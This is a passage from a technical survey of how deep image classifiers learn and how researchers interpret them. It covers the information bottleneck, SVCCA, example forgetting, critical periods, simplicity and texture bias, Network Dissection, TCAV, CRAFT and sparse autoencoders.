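*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves an upper limit on a layer's superfluous information, which is the information it carries about the image but not about the label. The limit depends on how widely the activations of same-class images scatter, so it tightens as this scatter shrinks late in training. The proof offers an explanation for late compression that doesn't depend on random wandering of the weights, but it doesn't show how fast the superfluous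 information itself falls.

Better estimators have not restored support for the simple two-phase account. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov and colleagues (2023) reduce the data and the activations to fewer numbers, as JPEG does with a photograph, and then estimate the information between the reduced versions. They tested the method on cases with known answers, then applied it to an MNIST classifier. They found no clear large-scale compression after the fitting phase, and they suggest that real networks may alternate several times between fitting and compression.

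### How units share the information

The information plane treats a layer as a whole. Two layers at the same point on it can divide their information among their units in completely different ways. Partial information decomposition, which a group in Göttingen has applied to neural networks, is an attempt to describe this division. For two units T₁ and T₂ and a label Y, it splits the total into four parts:

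I(T₁,T₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either unit provides alone. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each unit, and S is synergistic information, which the two units provide only together.

Suppose the label is "cow" or "horse" with equal probability, and two units each output 0 or 1. If both units output 1 for a cow and 0 for a horse, I(T;Y) is 1 bit, and that bit is redundant because removing either unit doesn't lose it. Suppose instead that the units give different outputs for a cow and equal outputs for a horse, and each unit outputs 1 half the time for either animal. Neither unit alone then has any information about the label, but together they determine it. I(T;Y) is still 1 bit, but the bit is synergistic, so removing either unit destroys it.

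The distinction matters to anyone who tries to interpret single units. A researcher who examined the units one at a time in the second case would conclude that neither had anything to do with cows. The difficulty is in the calculation. Ordinary mutual information supplies three equations for two units:

I(T₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(T₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(T₁,T₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The decomposition for two units has four unknown parts, so researchers need an additional definition of redundancy, and the several they have proposed do not always agree. The number of parts grows from 4 for two units to 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. A complete decomposition of a layer with hundreds of channels is therefore infeasible, and researchers who apply the method to a large vision network have to group units or examine small samples of them.

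### Measurements on photographs

Most of the evidence so far concerns short binary strings and handwritten digits. Only six of the 20 studies in Geiger's table used colour photographs (first authors Balda, Cheng, Darlow, Jónsson, Kirsch and Wickstrøm).

| Study | Networks | Colour photographs | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balda and colleagues | Fully connected, LeNet, DenseNet | CIFAR | No |
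| Cheng and colleagues | Fully connected, convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Mixed |
| Darlow and Storkey | ResNet | CINIC-10 | Yes |
| Jónsson and colleagues | VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | Yes |
| Kirsch and colleagues | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Yes |
| Wickstrøm and colleagues | Fully connected, convolutional, VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | Mixed |

LeNet, DenseNet, ResNet and VGG16 are convolutional designs, and the last three are deep enough to resemble the networks that engineers use. The photographs are much less realistic, since CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 consist of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Shwartz-Ziv describes Darlow and Storkey's data as ImageNet, but Geiger lists CINIC-10, which contains shrunken ImageNet pictures. None of the 20 studies used full-size photographs or a vision transformer. No two of the six used the same set of estimators, so it is hard to tell whether their results differ because of the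 networks or the measurements.

In *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy*, Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019) avoided bins by calculating entropy from a matrix of similarities between the activations for every pair of images in a batch. Using similarities makes the method practical for a network as wide as VGG16, but also makes the result depend on distances between activations, as Geiger's account would predict.

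One study found a fitting phase and a compression phase, but the compression appeared mostly on the training images, especially with harder datasets. With early stopping, a standard precaution that ends training once performance on separate test images stops improving, training tended to end before compression began. The study suggests that compression may be connected with overfitting, which is nearly the opposite of the original claim that it protects networks from overfitting.

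Progress since then has been slow. The previous work surveyed in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes no further than VGG16 on CIFAR-10, for which the paper cites a 2023 study that found both phases. It calls that study the first of its kind, although Geiger's table already contained two analyses of VGG16. It also notes that a 2020 estimator for convolutional networks could not handle layers as wide as those of VGG or ResNet.

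Convolutional layers are especially hard to measure because they are so large. In the studies that Geiger reviewed, they seemed to keep every image in the dataset distinct throughout training, which leaves no compression to detect. He also reports that Goldfeld and colleagues found that activations in convolutional networks cluster by class, but that the information plane does not show this because the layers have too many dimensions. A flat curve for a vision network is therefore weak evidence that its representation has stopped changing.

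A falling curve is more informative, since it suggests that images have become harder to tell apart at the scale the estimator uses. But it measures only the amount of information a layer retains. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every horse on sand. A layer that retains only the ground and one that retains only the animal's shape could have exactly the same coordinates on the information plane. The curve would not show that the first layer would fail on a cow at the beach.

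Darlow and Storkey came closer to finding out which details disappear. According to Shwartz-Ziv, they trained a second network to generate images from a layer's activations, and used its success to calculate a lower bound on the layer's information about the input. The bound rose briefly and then fell for much longer. This doesn't prove that the information itself fell, because it may only have become harder for the second network to extract. The generated images are more informative than the bound. Late in training, images generated from the same activations varied more from one another but kept the features that mattered for the class.

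## Other experiments on the course of training

Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, and that training is hard to understand because it is complex. Many researchers have therefore tracked quantities that are easier to measure than mutual information, such as how much a layer resembles its final state or which images the network gets right. To explain the changes they record, researchers usually have to train the network again with different data or a different procedure.

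### How layers settle

One way to track how a layer changes during training is to save the network at intervals and compare the layer at each checkpoint with its final state. Comparing it unit by unit works badly, because information can move between units. Suppose that early in training one unit measures the amount of grass in an image, g, and another the amount of sky, s, and that by the end the two units output g + s and g − s. Neither matches an earlier unit, but g and s can still be calculated from the pair.

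Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced a comparison that ignores such changes. The name stands for singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which has four steps:

1. Run the same images through both versions of the layer, so that each unit has a list of activations, one per image.
2. In each version, find the weighted combinations of units, or directions, along which the activations vary most. Keep just enough of them to account for 99% of the variation. The rest are mostly noise.
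3. Find the direction in the first version and the direction in the second that correlate most strongly across the images. Then find the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continue until the smaller version has no directions left.
4. Average the correlations ρ over the k pairs:

similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_k) / k

Correlations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 would give a similarity of 0.6. In the grass and sky example the similarity is 1, because sums and differences of the later units recover the earlier ones exactly.

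A few directions can matter much more than the rest. Raghu and colleagues kept only 25 directions in a fully connected layer of 512 units, choosing those that best matched a second network trained from different starting weights. The original network remained nearly as accurate as before.

They then trained a convolutional network and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared every layer at each checkpoint with every layer of the finished network. Except for the very top layers, the layers approached their final state in order, starting with those nearest the image. Recurrent networks, which process sequences, behaved similarly.

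Raghu and colleagues used this result to propose Freeze Training, a method to reduce the computation needed for training. It stops updating one layer at a time, from the bottom up, at regular intervals. On average over ten runs, it saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. Freeze Training also partially tests the claim that early layers settle first, since freezing a layer that still needed to change should have reduced accuracy. The test is only partial because the later layers kept training and may have adapted to early layers that were frozen too soon.

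The measure may exaggerate the pattern. Before its activation function, a first convolutional layer is a linear function of small patches of pixels, and the comparison ignores most linear changes. With enough filters, such a layer could closely resemble its final state before training begins. The average also covers only as many directions as the smaller version has, so an early checkpoint with 20 directions would score 1 against a final layer that contained those 20 and 100 others. Even if early layers do settle first, the result doesn't explain why.

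### Images that a network learns and forgets

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, followed individual training images instead of layers. Each time an image appeared in a batch, they recorded whether the network classified it correctly. A forgetting event occurs when the network gets an image right at one presentation and wrong at the next. An image is unforgettable if the network never gets it wrong after first getting it right.

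They then removed the images with the fewest forgetting events and trained a new network from scratch on the rest.

| Dataset | Unforgettable in all five runs | Removable with little or no loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.7% | 80% |
| MNIST with the pixels of every image rearranged in the same way | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 30% |

When the researchers removed CIFAR-10 images at random instead, accuracy fell quickly. They also removed images in groups of 5,000. Removing a group usually hurt accuracy more when the network had forgotten its images more often, but this trend reversed for the most forgotten images, some of which may have had wrong labels.

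How often a network forgets an image depends mainly on the image and much less on chance differences between training runs. The forgetting counts from runs with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.89. When Toneva and colleagues replaced the real weight updates with shuffled ones, the network forgot images at most twice. When they gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels, none of these images was unforgettable, and they were among the most forgotten. The ranking also carried over to a larger network, which performed almost as well when trained without the 30% of images that a smaller network had forgotten least.

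The experiment of removing images and retraining gives good evidence that these networks did not need the easiest images, but it doesn't explain what makes an image easy. Toneva and colleagues describe the unforgettable images as those with obvious features of their class, such as a plane in a clear sky, and give a truck on a brown background as one example of a forgettable image. The network might have quickly learned to recognize the plane, or it might have learned to recognize only the sky. The method also requires a training run on the full dataset to find out which images to remove, and all three datasets consist of very small images.

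Benkert, Aribido and AlRegib (2021), in *Explaining Deep Models Through Forgettable Learning Dynamics*, presented such counts as an explanation in their own right. They studied segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, using seismic images of rock layers. A heat map of the forgetting events at each pixel highlighted the boundaries between classes. They then generated extra training images that varied the appearance of one rare class. This reduced forgetting more than rotating the training images did, but it raised accuracy on the rare class only from 38% to 44%, while rotation raised it to 53%. In this small study, forgetting was therefore an unreliable guide to how well the network had learned a class.

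### Blurred images early in training

Kittens and human infants that see poorly during an early critical period can have impaired vision for life, even if their eyes are later corrected. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in artificial networks. They shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged them again to remove fine detail. They trained a convolutional network on these blurred images for a chosen number of epochs, then on sharp ones for another 160. They also trained a control network on sharp images for 160 epochs.

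If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error was up to three times that of the control. In a second experiment, Achille and colleagues blurred the images for only 40 epochs but varied when the blur began. The damage was greatest at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving fast. Blur that began much later did little or no harm.

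Networks first trained on upside-down images or scrambled labels recovered fully. Those first trained on pure random noise ended up worse than the control but better than those first trained on blurred images. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about images from noise, but wrongly learns from blur that images have no fine structure.

Achille and colleagues still found a critical period when the learning rate was constant, although it lasted longer. A falling learning rate could otherwise have explained the result. In the main experiment it fell by 3% per epoch, to about 16% of its initial value by epoch 60, so a network first trained on sharp images then might have taken steps too small to recover. Achille and colleagues also found a critical period in a ResNet, in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, and with a different training algorithm. The impairment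 was greater in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) extends the claim to networks with no activation functions.

These experiments are strong evidence about causes, because the researchers chose what to change in the data and when. The proposed mechanism is less certain. Achille and colleagues measured the Fisher information of the weights, summarised by its trace:

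tr F = average of ‖∇ log p(y | x; θ)‖²

Here p(y | x; θ) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x. The average runs over the images and over labels drawn from the network's own output probabilities. The trace is large if small changes to the weights would greatly change those probabilities, so it roughly measures how strongly the output depends on the connections.

The Fisher information rose steeply early in training and then fell, even as accuracy continued to improve slowly. This rise and fall closely followed the network's sensitivity to blur. In a network trained on sharp images, the middle layers had most of the Fisher information. After a long period of training on blurred images, the top layers had most of it, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after the images became sharp. Achille and colleagues infer that a network forms its strong connections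 early and then loses the ability to redistribute them.

This account is reasonable, but it rests on a correlation. They measured the Fisher information but did not change it independently of the data, so it may accompany the loss of flexibility rather than cause it. They also compare the rise and fall of the Fisher information to the two phases of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, but the gradients in their own networks showed no clear trend, which is further evidence against gradient noise as the cause of a second phase.

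Other researchers have claimed that early blur can be an advantage. Vogelsang and colleagues argued in 2018 that newborns treated for cataracts may later have trouble with faces because their vision was too sharp at first, and supported this with simulations on a neural network. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, objected that a network tested at several resolutions benefits from training on several resolutions, in any order. Using the same network and data but a modified method, they found no advantage in starting with blurred images.

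### Simple cues and complex ones

A network may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them because grass is a simpler cue than a cow's shape. Training tends to find simple solutions, which is known as simplicity bias. Many researchers have welcomed this bias as a reason networks generalise well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that it can also make networks ignore good evidence.

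In one experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class showed a zero and a car, and images in the other showed a one and a truck. Either half is enough to classify almost every image. GoogLeNet, one of the networks in the experiment, reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone.

To find out which half of the image a trained network relied on, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another, randomly chosen image, so that it no longer gave any information about the label. Four convolutional networks had classified the original images perfectly. Replacing the photographs barely changed their outputs, while replacing the digits left the outputs unrelated to the label. The networks had learned to ignore the photographs completely, although they were well able to classify photographs.

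For artificial data, Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. They trained a network on data with one feature that needed a single piece and 249 features that needed more, and it used only the single-piece feature. When they removed that feature, networks learned the complex ones from the same amount of data and made no errors.

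The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on data with both kinds of feature reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, and an extensive search over training settings didn't improve this. They fitted at least 98% of the training examples, so they had presumably memorised many of those whose labels the simple feature did not determine.

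Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result. They consider a network with one hidden layer and data with d inputs. A simple input separates the classes with one threshold, a complex input needs two thresholds, and the rest are noise. After a small number of training steps, the network makes almost no errors on new data. Its weights on the simple input are then larger than those on the complex input by a factor that grows roughly as √d, and the weights on the complex input have hardly moved from their random starting values.

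Simon and colleagues want a theory of training to start from first principles and make predictions that experiments can check. By that standard, the theorem explains more than anything else in this line of work because, starting from the training rule, it derives what the network learns. But it applies only to a very small network and artificial data.

The idea is difficult to apply to ordinary photographs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers used partly artificial images because they had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. Nobody can count how many pieces a boundary based on "grass" would need. The cues in a photograph also overlap, whereas the digit and the photograph in the joined images are in separate places. Shah and colleagues call the extension to other data a conjecture.

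Two common remedies for simplicity bias failed on these datasets. Combining several networks helped a little, but they still ignored the complex features. Networks trained on adversarial examples ignored them too. Balancing the data may not be enough either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can harm a group whose images are more complex for the network, even when the groups have equal numbers of images and there is no obvious shortcut.

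### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested researchers' long-held assumption that convolutional networks recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four networks trained on ImageNet sorted the images into 16 categories. The table covers only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

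| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The networks differ sharply from people, but they also differ from each other, and AlexNet's answers were split fairly evenly between the two cues. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise, and these figures exclude answers that matched neither cue.

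Geirhos and colleagues made a copy of ImageNet in which every picture had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this copy chose shape over texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original ImageNet. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture came largely from the data.

Local detail was not enough to classify the pictures in the copy. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of pictures when it was trained and tested on the copy. This suggests that local detail is enough to lower the loss on ordinary ImageNet, and that a network learns to combine information across the image only when local detail is not enough. Simplicity bias could be the reason, but nobody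 can measure the simplicity of a texture the way Shah and colleagues measured that of their artificial features.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They find three flaws in the conflicting images:

- The "texture" also contains colour and fragments of shape.
- It covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture.
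- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also argue that when two cues conflict, a network may follow one because that cue stands out, even if the network relies more on the other in ordinary pictures.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network retained. To reduce texture, they smoothed the surfaces in each image but kept the edges. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffled the tiles. A 3-by-3 grid mainly breaks up an object's overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up its parts. A ResNet-50 with basic training retained 80% of its accuracy after smoothing, 83% with the 3-by-3 grid and 28% with the 6-by-6 grid. The 20 human participants retained 76% with the 6-by-6 grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks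 depend mainly on local shape.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers' measurements show that this kind of smoothing removes only about half the texture, and they chose most of their pictures because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since both find that standard networks depend on detail within small areas much more than people do. Their main disagreement is over whether to call this detail texture or shape.

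They also agree that the preference isn't fixed by the architecture. The same ResNet-50 design retained 62% of its accuracy with the fine grid when trained with a modern recipe, up from 28%. According to Burgert and colleagues, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traced texture bias mainly to the training objective and to data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). Subject matter also makes a difference, as networks for medical images relied more on colour and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

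Burgert and colleagues report that vision transformers and the newest convolutional designs depend less on local shape than a basic ResNet-50 does, so the older finding does not carry over unchanged to transformers. The models closest to people were trained on images paired with text. Because these models differ from older ones in several ways, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from attention layers and how much from better training.

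### Following features through training

It is much less clear whether the other findings hold for today's networks. Raghu, Toneva, Achille, Shah and their colleagues worked mainly with convolutional and fully connected networks that learned from labels, and none tested a vision transformer. Layers might settle in a different order in a transformer, where even the first layer can combine distant parts of an image. Forgetting events have no direct equivalent in self-supervised training, because the network learns without labels, for instance by filling in missing patches of an image.

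Newer methods try to follow particular features instead of whole layers. They build on the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Separate autoencoders for separate checkpoints would produce separate sets of features, with no guarantee that they correspond. A crosscoder instead learns one set for all checkpoints:

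a_c(x) ≈ W_c f(x) + b_c

Here a_c(x) is the layer's activations for image x at checkpoint c, and f(x) is a list of feature strengths that all checkpoints share. A penalty keeps most of these strengths at zero. The matrix W_c and the constants b_c are specific to checkpoint c and turn the shared features back into that checkpoint's activations. Each feature has its own column in W_c, whose length indicates how much the feature contributes at checkpoint c. If the column for a grass feature had lengths of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 at four successive checkpoints, the feature would have emerged mostly between the second and the third.

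*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to track how linguistic features emerge in language models. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) studies a similar question for vision. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) applies crosscoders to continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and may lose the earlier ones. It also warns against treating a crosscoder's features as ground truth. The crosscoder is itself a trained network with a penalty its designers chose, so a feature that seems to appear suddenly may partly reflect how the crosscoder divided up the activations.

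## Finding out what a trained network encodes

A researcher can record every activation of a trained network, but the activations aren't labelled with what they represent. For example, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 maps of numbers for each image, and no label identifies a map that responds to dogs. Researchers have four main ways to find out what activations mean. They can synthesise an image that strongly activates a unit, compare the unit's activation with image regions that people have labelled, find the direction in the layer that represents a chosen concept, or let an algorithm propose directions and then interpret them.

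### Synthesising an image for a unit

Feature visualization works like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly shifts the pixels a little in the direction that raises the chosen unit's activation:

x(t+1) = x(t) + η ∇ₓ[ a(x(t)) − λ R(x(t)) ]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, averaged over its map if the unit is a channel. R(x) is a penalty that is large for unnatural images, and λ sets its weight.

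Without the penalty, the result usually looks like television static. It activates the unit strongly, but a person can't learn anything from looking at it. A common choice for R is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of 101 pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1) has a penalty of 100, while a row that fades evenly from black to white has a penalty of 0.01. Some researchers also shift or rotate the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after small movements can build up. MACO, a method Fel introduced in his thesis, keeps the overall strength of coarse and fine patterns at the level found in natural photographs and changes only how those patterns line up.

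The penalty partly determines what the image looks like, so a smooth patch of green may reflect what the unit responds to or only the smoothness penalty. Each run also climbs towards a single peak. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, one run may produce a picture of a cat, and further runs from different noise may or may not produce a car. Someone can also alter a network so that its visualizations mislead.

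A person also has to interpret the finished picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) gave this as their reason for matching units directly with labelled concepts in *Network Dissection*.

### Comparing units with labelled regions

Network Dissection treats each convolutional unit as if it were a detector for some concept and measures how good a detector it would be. It needs images in which people have marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues combined several existing collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels. The procedure for one unit has four steps:

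1. Run every image in Broden through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept by the number that are either.

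The last step computes the intersection over union, or IoU, over the whole dataset, not one image. Suppose a unit has 300 active pixels, a concept covers 400, and 100 belong to both. The union contains 300 + 400 − 100 = 600 pixels, so the IoU is 100/600, or about 0.17. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best IoU exceeds 0.04, and they name it after the concept with the highest IoU.

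The cut-off is well above chance but still permits a loose match. The unit is active at only 0.5% of positions, so if its active pixels fell at random, the IoU could not exceed about 0.005. But with 300 active pixels and 400 concept pixels, 27 shared pixels are enough to pass, so 91% of a "dog" detector's active pixels could lie outside dogs. Even the example ResNet units that Bau and colleagues display on the project's website, for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, score only between 0.087 and 0.293. Changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but, according to the paper, not how the networks rank.

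Fixing the share of active pixels at 0.5% also lowers the scores for large concepts. If a concept covers 20% of all pixels, even a unit whose active pixels all lie inside it scores only about 0.5/20, or 0.025, and fails.

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most activated each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They counted a unit as interpretable if the raters agreed with a description that a person had written for an earlier study. For the interpretable units, they asked raters whether the automatic label fitted the patches, and a second group of raters judged the human descriptions in the same way.

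| Layer | Units that people could interpret | Automatic label fits | Human description fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% | 91% |

The automatic labels are poor in the first layer because Broden contains too few simple colours and textures to describe what the units there respond to. Colours and textures account for most of the matches in the first two layers, while more objects and parts appear in the fifth. This fits the traditional view that networks build objects out of simpler patterns. However, a match with "dog" doesn't show whether the unit responds to a dog's shape or its fur.

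Bau and colleagues compared networks by counting how many concepts had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because detecting stoves and sinks helps a network recognise a kitchen. AlexNets trained without labels developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of them, trained to colour black-and-white photographs, had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received a coloured input. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task.

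The paper's most important experiment tests whether single units are worth studying. Bau and colleagues rotated the whole representation in AlexNet's fifth layer, which replaced its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. A network that undoes the rotation afterwards gives exactly the same outputs, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and by less when the rotation was smaller.

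Reversible changes like this rotation led Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby to doubt the interpretation of single neurons. The rotation destroyed most of the matches, so individual units in this network were much closer to human concepts than random directions were. Training procedures can weaken this alignment between units and concepts. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, slightly improved an AlexNet's accuracy but greatly reduced its number of detectors.

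Network Dissection can only find concepts that are in its dataset, Broden. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit for a concept missing from Broden will score badly, even if its meaning is clear to people. The method can also mislabel such a unit. People described one unit as responding to "horizontal lines", but its best match in Broden was "crosswalk".

### Units that respond to several things

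Giving every unit one name also assumes that it has one meaning. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cellphones and rulers. Network Dissection would name such a unit after whichever concept overlapped more and leave out the other.

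The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a layer represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. As an example, take a layer with four units in which every concept activates exactly two:

| Concept | Active units |
|---|---|
| Grass | 1 and 2 |
| Wheel | 1 and 3 |
| Fur | 1 and 4 |
| Window | 2 and 3 |
| Beak | 2 and 4 |
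| Sand | 3 and 4 |

Four units can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair of units. Unit 1 is confusing on its own because it responds to grass, wheels and fur, but the other active unit identifies which of the three is present. The scheme works as long as few concepts occur at once. If all four units are active, the image may contain grass and sand, wheels and beaks, or fur and windows. With 768 units, the width of a common vision transformer, there are 294,528 possible pairs.

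Each concept in this example is a direction in the layer. Grass is the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), and a researcher can find it by measuring how far an activation extends along that direction, even though no unit stands for grass alone. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to look for directions, because a researcher who looks only at single units assumes that the layer contains no more concepts than units.

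The rotation experiment doesn't contradict this, because it compares units with random directions, not with the best ones. A unit can match "dog" far better than a random combination of units does and still be a worse dog detector than a well-chosen combination of twenty units.

### Directions for chosen concepts

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, finds a direction in a layer's activation space for any concept that a researcher can collect examples of. To test whether a network's "cow" output is sensitive to grass, the researcher runs perhaps 100 pictures of grass and 100 random pictures through the network and records the activations in one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the grass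 activations.

Next she takes photographs of cows and asks whether a small step along v would raise the "cow" score. If h(a) is the score that the rest of the network calculates from the layer's activations a, the sensitivity for an image x is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h gives the change in the class score for a small change in each activation, and the dot product weights these changes by the concept vector and adds them up. The TCAV score is the share of cow photographs for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. It doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so it is 0.8 whether grass raises the class score slightly or greatly in those 80 photographs.

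Training a classifier on a concept always produces a vector, even if the concept is meaningless. If a layer has 768 units, a flat boundary can separate almost any 100 pictures from any other 100, because there are more dimensions than pictures. The researcher must therefore check that the classifier works on new pictures. TCAV also repeats the procedure with different random pictures and compares the scores with those of vectors trained only on random pictures. These checks can't remove a bias in the examples. If all the grass pictures were taken on sunny days, the vector may partly represent sunshine.

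Net2Vec, which Fong and Andrea Vedaldi published in 2018, combines units in a similar way but uses labelled regions. It starts with the thresholded maps of Network Dissection, Mₖ(x), which are 1 where unit k is active and 0 elsewhere. For each concept it learns one weight per unit and predicts where the concept appears:

M(x) = σ( Σₖ wₖ Mₖ(x) )

Here σ turns the weighted sum at each pixel into a number between 0 and 1. If one unit detected dogs perfectly, a single large weight on that unit would be enough. Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts needed several units and that the same unit often contributed to several concepts, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. Bau and colleagues had also expected concepts to align with combinations of units, but they examined single units to measure how far a network separates concepts by itself.

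Both methods depend on what the researcher thinks to test for. If a network recognises cows by the yellow tags in their ears, a researcher using TCAV will discover this only if they already suspect it and collect pictures of ear tags.

### Directions found without a list

Another family of methods extracts directions from the activations first and leaves the naming until later. One of these is CRAFT, which Fel presents in his thesis. It takes images that the network assigns to one class, cuts them into smaller crops, and records the activations of one layer for every crop. These form a table A with one row per crop. CRAFT then approximates the table as a product:

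A ≈ Z D

Each row of D is a direction, and each row of Z lists how much of each direction a crop contains. Neither Z nor D may contain negative numbers, so a crop is always represented by adding concepts, never subtracting them. To name a direction, the researcher looks at the crops with the largest coefficients for it. If they all show horns, she calls the direction "horns". CRAFT also estimates how much each concept matters to the class score.

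*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) points out that several popular methods solve this same problem and differ only in the restrictions they place on Z and D.

| Method | Restriction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Each row of Z selects a single direction | Every crop belongs to exactly one concept |
| ICE | All directions are at right angles to each other | There can't be more concepts than units |
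| CRAFT | No negative numbers in Z or D | Concepts can only be added |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network calculates Z, and few of its entries differ from zero | There can be far more concepts than units, but few at a time |

The restriction for sparse autoencoders is the one that suits superposition. They also train in batches, like any other network, so they can process hundreds of millions of activations. In its simplest form, a sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector v into a list of coefficients φ(v) and then back into an approximation v̂:

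φ(v) = ReLU( W_enc (v − b) )

v̂ = W_dec φ(v) + b

The columns of W_dec are the directions. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants b to minimise

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σᵢ φᵢ(v)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the coefficients, which ReLU keeps non-negative.

The four-unit layer shows how the second term can lead to concepts. Grass produces the activation (1, 1, 0, 0). An autoencoder with one direction per unit can reconstruct it exactly with two coefficients of 1, which makes the second term 2λ. An autoencoder with a direction of length 1 halfway between units 1 and 2 needs only one coefficient, √2, which makes the second term about 1.41λ. If grass occurs often, training therefore tends to produce a direction for it. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the second term by making the directions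 longer and the coefficients smaller.

The penalty also makes the coefficients too small. With λ = 0.2, the loss for the grass direction is lowest at a coefficient of 1.31, not 1.41. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest coefficients.

### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2

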